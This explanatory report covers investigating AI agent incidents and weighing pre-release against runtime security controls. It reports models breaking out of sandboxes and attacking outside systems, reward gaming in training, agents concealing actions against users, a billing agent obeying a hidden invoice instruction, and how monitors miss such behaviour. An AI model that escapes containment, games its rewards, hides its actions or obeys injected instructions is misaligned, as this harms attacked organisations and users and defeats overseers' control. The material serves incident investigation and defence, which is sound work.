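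Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover this duty. Under the July amendment, the office also receives some reports about high-risk systems, including those from companies whose system runs on their own general-purpose model.

None of these deadlines is counted from when the harm happens. If a 72-hour deadline had applied to Anthropic's April incidents, the company could have met it and still left the victims uninformed for three months. Only earlier detection would have shortened that period.

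### Finding the cause

Nelson and colleagues recommend reconstructing the sequence of events and then looking for underlying causes. With an AI system, a team can go further by replaying the incident with one thing changed. For example, it might remove the sentence about having no internet access, or give the fictional company a name that no real company uses. Anthropic is running experiments of this kind.

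The replays must start from the situation that caused the incident. Only about one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic searched was part of an incident, so repeating ordinary tests at random would almost never reproduce one. The replays should use simulated tools that don't carry out real actions, because a successful replay would otherwise be another attack.

Suppose a team replays an incident 100 times with the original prompt and 100 times with a clearer one. The agent attacks four times with the original prompt and never with the clearer one. If the prompt made no difference, each attack would be equally likely to occur in either group, so the chance that all four would occur with the original prompt is (1/2)⁴, or about 6 percent. The team should run more replays before concluding that the original prompt contributed to the attacks.

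Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, which a model could pass by cheating, contributed to the incidents. In February, it had noticed an earlier version of Mythos gaming its rewards and threw away three days of training. In April, it stopped changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them.

To test its suspicion, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before that training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that such training can produce this behaviour, but weaker evidence about the actual incidents, because ordinary training mixes flawed tasks with many sound ones.

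### Testing whether the fix generalises

A fix for a model's behaviour may work only for the incident that prompted it. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Closing the connection that should not have been open would have prevented Anthropic's three incidents, but not this one.

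The team should therefore test the fix on cases that differ more and more from the original. Suppose the billing agent paid a $90 refund because of a hidden instruction in an invoice, and the team then added a warning about invoices to the system prompt.

| Test | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|
| The same invoice | The fix does not work at all |
| The same instruction in other words or another language | The fix depends on the wording |
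| The instruction in an email or customer comment | The fix covers only invoices |
| An instruction to reveal an address instead of paying a refund | The fix covers only refunds |
| An honest invoice that mentions a refund | The fix blocks legitimate work |

Someone who didn't write the fix should write some of the test cases and keep them secret until the fix is ready. Otherwise the team may adjust the prompt until it passes every known case. The team then adds the cases to the regression tests and monitors the repaired agent more closely for a while after it returns to service.

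Organizations can also use an incident to improve the controls they apply before a test or release. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check the test environment's isolation before every evaluation and to have the model look for a way out under close human supervision. Testers should also confirm that each challenge has a solution, because an agent facing an offline target or an impossible task will often look for another way to succeed, which can lead it outside the exercise. A company that uses agents can apply the same idea by checking what its agent does when the invoice service is down.

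### Who should investigate

The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents from several developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and that some of those agents had tried to hide what they had done. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. It thinks independent researchers should lead or at least thoroughly review these investigations.

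Anthropic's own account partly supports METR's argument. On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). A month later, it also described two alignment failures. The models had explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic's first search had also missed the January break-in. A company has an interest in blaming a misconfigured network, which it can fix in a week, rather than a product it wants to sell.

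But Anthropic made both corrections itself, and nobody knows whether outsiders would have made them sooner. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts first.

METR asks that investigators be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also ask the developer to retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. In July, Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR could read all the transcripts and run the relevant models. Its announcement did not mention training data or staff interviews. Without the training data, METR could describe what the models did but could not properly check Anthropic's suspicion that flawed training tasks contributed.

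Companies have real reasons to limit access. Anthropic planned to publish only one transcript at first, lightly redacted, because publishing the others could harm the organisations its models had attacked. Training data and methods are trade secrets. Letting outsiders run a model without its safeguards can also be dangerous, and a misunderstanding over such an arrangement had caused the incidents.

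Most of these reasons are better arguments against publication than against an outside investigation. Investigators can sign confidentiality agreements, work on the developer's isolated machines and publish conclusions without the victims' names. Trade secrets are a harder problem when the investigators also work for competitors, but a developer can let them search its training data without copying it.

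An investigator also has to be free to disagree with the developer. METR needs a developer's permission to see most of what it asks for, and a testing company such as Irregular may depend on developers for its income. California's law does not protect evaluation companies from retaliation when they report a danger or take part in a government investigation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A developer can reduce this problem by agreeing with the investigator, before any incident, on access, payment and the right to publish.

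Most companies that use agents will never commission an investigation on this scale. They can still appoint an investigator who did not build or approve the agent, and require their model supplier by contract to preserve records and answer questions. For an incident like the storage agent's deletion, one person with the logs, a copy of its memory and a few days to run replays may be enough.

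## Dividing the work between early and runtime controls

After an incident, a company can rarely afford every improvement its staff propose, so it may have to choose between more testing before each release and a better monitor for the running system. People who work on the security of AI agents, many of whom sell one of the two, disagree about which should come first.

### Three positions

An agent that uses a valid password or access key looks normal until somebody notices the combined effect of its actions. By then, runtime detection may only reveal damage already done. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Agent Threat Response*, therefore wants companies to put early controls first. They would list their agents, remove exposed credentials and plant fake ones that raise an alarm when used, before turning to monitoring the agents' behaviour. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding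 exposed credentials. The company found more than ten secrets on 44 percent of the machines that attackers compromised in one wave of thefts. An agent on such a machine could have wide access, though compromised machines may not be typical.

The case for putting runtime controls first is that an agent's behaviour depends on live inputs that no test contains. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) call governing agents "a runtime problem" because a model chooses each action and its details as it acts. Their company, Aurite AI, is testing its own runtime control layer in private pilots.

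Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, add that many violations come from a sequence of actions. An agent may have good reasons both to read a customer database and to send email. Ordinary access control checks the two permissions separately, so it can't forbid an email to an outsider just because the agent has read the database. Kaptein and Khan both hold positions at a company called Kyvvu.

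Others who hold this view sell runtime products. Stamper (2026) asks security chiefs for "runtime-first thinking" in *Real risks live at runtime*, a post on the blog of Sysdig, which sells runtime security. CrowdStrike, which sells software that monitors users' computers, calls the user's computer the new control point for agent security in *Securing AI Where It Executes*.

A third group holds that neither stage can replace the other. Wise argues in *Build Time vs. Runtime* that each stage catches a different class of failure. The article appeared on the website of Zenity, which sells controls for both stages.

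Some members of this group do not sell security products. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries recommend overlapping layers of controls, so that no single failure exposes the whole system. Anderson (2026), at the insurer GEICO, similarly proposes in *The Agentic SDLC* checks while an agent writes code, checks before release, and monitoring afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats such layering as a core principle of risk management.

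The positions are closer than they sound. McDaniel wants both early and runtime controls and argues about their order. Kaptein and colleagues think every organisation should keep its access control and content filters. The dispute is about where to spend additional money, and none of these works offers measurements to settle it. Oswal and Cadeddu say their paper is not an evaluation, and Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments.

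The closest thing to data is a 2026 survey of 445 IT and security professionals by Zenity and the Cloud Security Alliance, which Wise cites. It found that 53 percent of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, and 47 percent had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Wise takes this as a sign that most of the risk appears at runtime. But an agent can exceed its intended permissions only if its actual permissions are wider, and a team can fix that before release.

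Wise's main example has the same weakness. A sales agent is meant to read customer records and draft emails, but it can also send them. If instructions hidden in an incoming message tell it to forward a customer's history to a stranger, it has the access to comply. If software limited the agent to drafts, as the design intended, a person would have to send the email.

Nearly all harm happens after release, because a system that nobody uses can seldom hurt anyone. This alone doesn't favour runtime controls, because the choice of control depends more on when the cause of the harm appears and whether anyone can act on it in time.

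### Five questions about replacing an early control

When a company can reverse a harm, catching the mistake later may cost the company less than preventing it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to sort an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require a person's approval for actions such as deleting critical records. They also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. For irreversible harm, removing the agent's ability to cause it is safer than monitoring, because even a good blocking monitor misses some actions.

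After-the-fact review prevents harm only if staff can respond before it becomes permanent. Stamper cites Sysdig's target of detecting an attack on a cloud system within five seconds, working out what is happening in the next five minutes and responding in another five. An agent that acts every 20 seconds would take about 30 actions in that time. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a faster method, a kill switch that their software checks before every action, so a stop order takes effect at the agent's next step. But if the checking service fails, the agent can't work at all.

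Records of an agent's activity may not reveal harm. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access and reviews its permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. Detection is delayed because the activity in the log looks like a trusted agent's usual work. A similar problem arises when an agent uses an employee's log-in, because no one can tell from the records which of them acted.

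A common method of runtime detection learns a program's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. Sysdig concedes that this method does not work for AI agents. An agent may take different steps each time it does the same task, and actions that would look suspicious in other software, such as running commands, are part of its ordinary work. Before relying on a monitor, a team can mix the logs of 20 harmful and 20 harmless cases and ask a reviewer to separate them. If the reviewer can't, the team needs an early control or a more detailed log.

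A defender's options at runtime depend on whether it controls the running system. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. A company may govern all the agents involved, share a platform with other companies under agreed rules, or send its agent onto the open internet. In each successive setting, more of the useful controls belong to somebody else. A company can switch off its own billing agent, but if a customer's agent keeps asking for refunds, the company can only refuse to deal with it.

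Vadlamani and colleagues say that many of the most consequential behaviours emerge only after deployment, but they do not estimate what share of the risk arrives then. A team can make a rough estimate by checking whether the cause of each past incident existed on release day. Some incidents have causes from both periods. For example, the storage agent had permission to delete folders from the start, but the outdated note and the customer records came later. For a new system with no incidents, the team can start from its inventory of what might change.

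When much of the risk arises after release, relying more on runtime controls makes sense only if the defender controls the running system. Otherwise the defender has to account for that risk before release, because they cannot deal with it afterwards.

### A model with 100 units of loss

Suppose a system without security controls would cause 100 units of loss in an average year. A share s of this loss comes from causes that arrive after release. Early controls remove 80 percent of the risk that is present at release, and runtime controls stop half of everything that remains. The expected loss is then

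100 × (1 − 0.8 × (1 − s)) × 0.5

In a stable system, 10 of 100 units of risk might appear after release. Early controls remove 72 of the 90 units present at release, leaving 18. The 10 later units bring the total to 28, and runtime controls halve that to 14.

In a fast-changing system, 60 of the 100 units might arrive after release. Early controls can then remove only 32 of the 40 units present at release, and runtime controls reduce the remaining 68 to 34.

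Runtime controls alone would leave 50 units in either system. Early controls alone would leave fewer if less than 37.5 percent of the risk arrives later, and more if a larger share does. With these figures, each owner loses least by using both kinds of control, but the stable system's owner should buy early controls first and the changing system's owner should buy runtime controls first.

Adding runtime controls to early ones is worthwhile only if the addition saves more than it costs. It saves 14 units in the stable system and 34 in the changing one. If the runtime controls cost 20 units a year, they are worth adding only in the changing system.

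The model doesn't account for early controls that also reduce later risk, such as permission limits, which keep working whatever the agent learns. If these limits removed 30 percent of the later risk in the changing system, early controls alone would reduce the loss to 50 instead of 68, and both kinds together would reduce it to 25. This is a good argument for McDaniel's order even in a system that changes a lot.

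An average yearly loss of 100 units could also mean one loss of 10,000 units every century. A company that couldn't survive such a loss should spend more on preventing it than the average alone would justify.

### When both controls miss the same things

The model's second step is the weaker one. It assumes that runtime controls stop half of what early controls miss, but a team usually measures its monitor on a general set of attacks rather than on the ones that early controls missed.

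Suppose the monitor stops 60 percent of the harm that early controls would have removed, but only 10 percent of the harm that they miss. Alone, it would stop 45 of the stable system's 90 units of initial risk, so it would score 50 percent in a test. After the early controls remove 72 units, it stops only 1.8 of the remaining 18. It still stops half of the 10 later units, so the final loss is 21.2 instead of 14.

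| Controls in use | Stable system, 10% arrives later | Changing system, 60% arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Runtime only | 50 | 50 |
| Early only | 28 | 68 |
| Both, and the monitor stops half of what is left | 14 | 34 |
| Both, but the monitor stops only 10% of the initial risk that is left | 21.2 | 37.2 |
| Both, but the monitor stops only 10% of all the risk that is left | 25.2 | 61.2 |

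Early and runtime controls share blind spots when the same people or tools supply both. If a team writes its tests and its monitoring rules from one threat model, neither will cover anything the threat model leaves out. Oswal and Cadeddu warn about safety checks that run inside the agent's program, because the same team changes the agent and the checks in the same release and under the same pressure.

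Two tools can also have the same weakness. According to Anderson, code scanners and AI reviewers both miss race conditions, in which an attacker changes something between a security check and the action that the check allowed. Anderson was writing in the first half of 2026, and newer models may find more of these flaws. A second tool can also discard real vulnerabilities that the first one found. In a study that Anderson cites, the best AI filter removed 92.7 percent of a scanner's false alarms but also 22.25 percent of the real vulnerabilities.

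To measure how often its runtime monitor misses the same flaws as its early tests, a team can keep a list of the flaws those tests missed and run the monitor on them. If the monitor catches a much smaller share of these than of flaws in general, the team should choose a monitor that uses a different model or different information.

### Three systems compared

The table applies the five questions to three systems. The percentages in the last row are assumptions.

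| Question | Openly downloadable model | Coding agent with memory and weekly updates | Medical device with a fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the defender reverse the harm? | No, and nobody can recall the copies | Usually for code, but not for leaked passwords | Not if a missed diagnosis delays treatment |
| How fast does it happen? | At any time after the download | Often within seconds | Within minutes or hours |
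| Do the records show it? | The developer has no records of private use | Partly | Only once doctors know the correct diagnosis |
| Does the defender control the running system? | No | Yes | Partly, because hospitals run it |
| How much of the risk arrives later? | Much of it, through fine-tuning and new tools | Perhaps 60% | Perhaps 10% |

### An openly downloadable model

A developer's runtime controls don't protect copies of its model that other people run. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that protection has to move into training and to the platforms that host the copies. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open models and therefore has an interest in showing that it can do so safely.

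The developer should first fund tampering tests and training-data filtering, which survives fine-tuning better than most protections. In a tampering test, the developer's staff fine-tune the model for a dangerous purpose and measure what it can then do. Testing only the unmodified model would show the minimum an attacker could get from it.

Tse and colleagues also recommend comparing the result with what people can already get from other models. A model that offers nothing new may add little risk, but small increases can accumulate over successive releases.

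Staged release gives the developer a period in which runtime controls still work. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings. It then gave more people access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing the safety evaluations. Until a developer publishes the weights, it can log requests, block users or withdraw the model.

After a model is published, hosting platforms can check who downloads it and watch for dangerous versions. This protection is limited because modified copies don't reliably keep the original's restrictions when someone uploads them again.

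The developer has divided the work wrongly if its release plan depends on a filter that any user can delete. Another sign of a wrong division is that outside testers find a dangerous ability that the developer's own tampering tests missed. During a staged release, the developer can still keep the weights private, but once they are public it can only warn people and test the next model more thoroughly.

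### A coding agent with memory and weekly updates

If 60 percent of a coding agent's risk arises after deployment, runtime controls prevent more harm than early ones. The company should still begin by limiting what the agent can access, because a password can leak in a second and the leak can't be undone. Credentials that cover one task and then expire also protect every later version of the agent. Most of the remaining budget should go to a monitor that can block irreversible commands and to automatic tests after each change.

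Anderson cites a study in which critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6 percent after an AI model revised code five times without security checks. Anderson therefore wants companies to repeat the checks at least every five rounds. The study better supports checking sooner, because the increase has already happened by the fifth round. If the checks are automatic and use few resources, companies can run them after every round.

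Anderson also thinks that human review has effectively stopped working as a security control, because developers dismiss 65 percent of the problems that AI flags during code review. But Anderson cites another study in which almost two-thirds of a scanner's findings were false alarms. If the AI's findings are about as accurate as the scanner's, developers might be right to dismiss that many. The company should check a sample of the dismissed findings before it gives up on human review.

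Some early work has to protect the runtime controls. Hidden instructions in a coding agent's configuration files can compromise all the code the agent writes, so a person should approve every change to those files. In another attack that Anderson describes, a malicious tool could show the approver a harmless script and then run a different one. The agent's program therefore has to run exactly the text that the person approved.

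Each weekly update can also make the monitor less accurate. Wise advises companies to measure an agent's normal behaviour again after every meaningful change.

The monitor's log helps the company judge whether it has divided its money well between early and runtime controls. If the monitor keeps blocking attempts to read passwords that the agent never needs, the company is paying for a runtime control to do what a permission limit should do. If harmful actions get through, and investigators trace them to lessons or updates that arrived after the last test, the company needs a better monitor or more frequent tests.

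### A medical device with a fixed model

Suppose the company that sells software for finding strokes on brain scans leaves its model unchanged after release. Most of the risk is present at release, so the company should first fund thorough testing on scans from many hospitals, scanner types and patient groups. A radiologist should also read every scan, because a runtime monitor is unlikely to recognise a missed stroke. If the company had a monitor that could, it would be better to build that monitor into the product.

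A fixed model can still become less accurate, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. The company's first runtime control should therefore be a simple check of each scan's source and settings. If they differ from those used in testing, the software gives no result and leaves the scan to the radiologist. This check works immediately because it doesn't require the correct diagnosis.

The company also has to compare the software's results with the final diagnoses. Suppose the software found 92 percent of strokes in testing, and a hospital treats 200 strokes a year. The software should miss about 16 a year. If its detection rate falls to 85 percent, it will miss about 30, which is 3.6 standard deviations above the expected number. One hospital would need a year to collect that much evidence, but 12 such hospitals could collect it in a month by pooling their results. Pooling could hide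 a problem that affects only one hospital's scanner, so the company should also compare results by type of scanner.

Mirto and colleagues note that EU medical device law requires manufacturers to monitor their products after they go on sale. The FDA's guidance on change plans is final, but its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a non-binding draft.

If the software misses more strokes at a hospital than it did in testing, that is a sign the company has divided the work wrongly between early and runtime controls. If the software has performed badly there from the start, the tests before release probably left out patients or scanners like that hospital's. If it performed well at first and then got worse, more of the risk arises after release than the company assumed, and the company should move money into monitoring.
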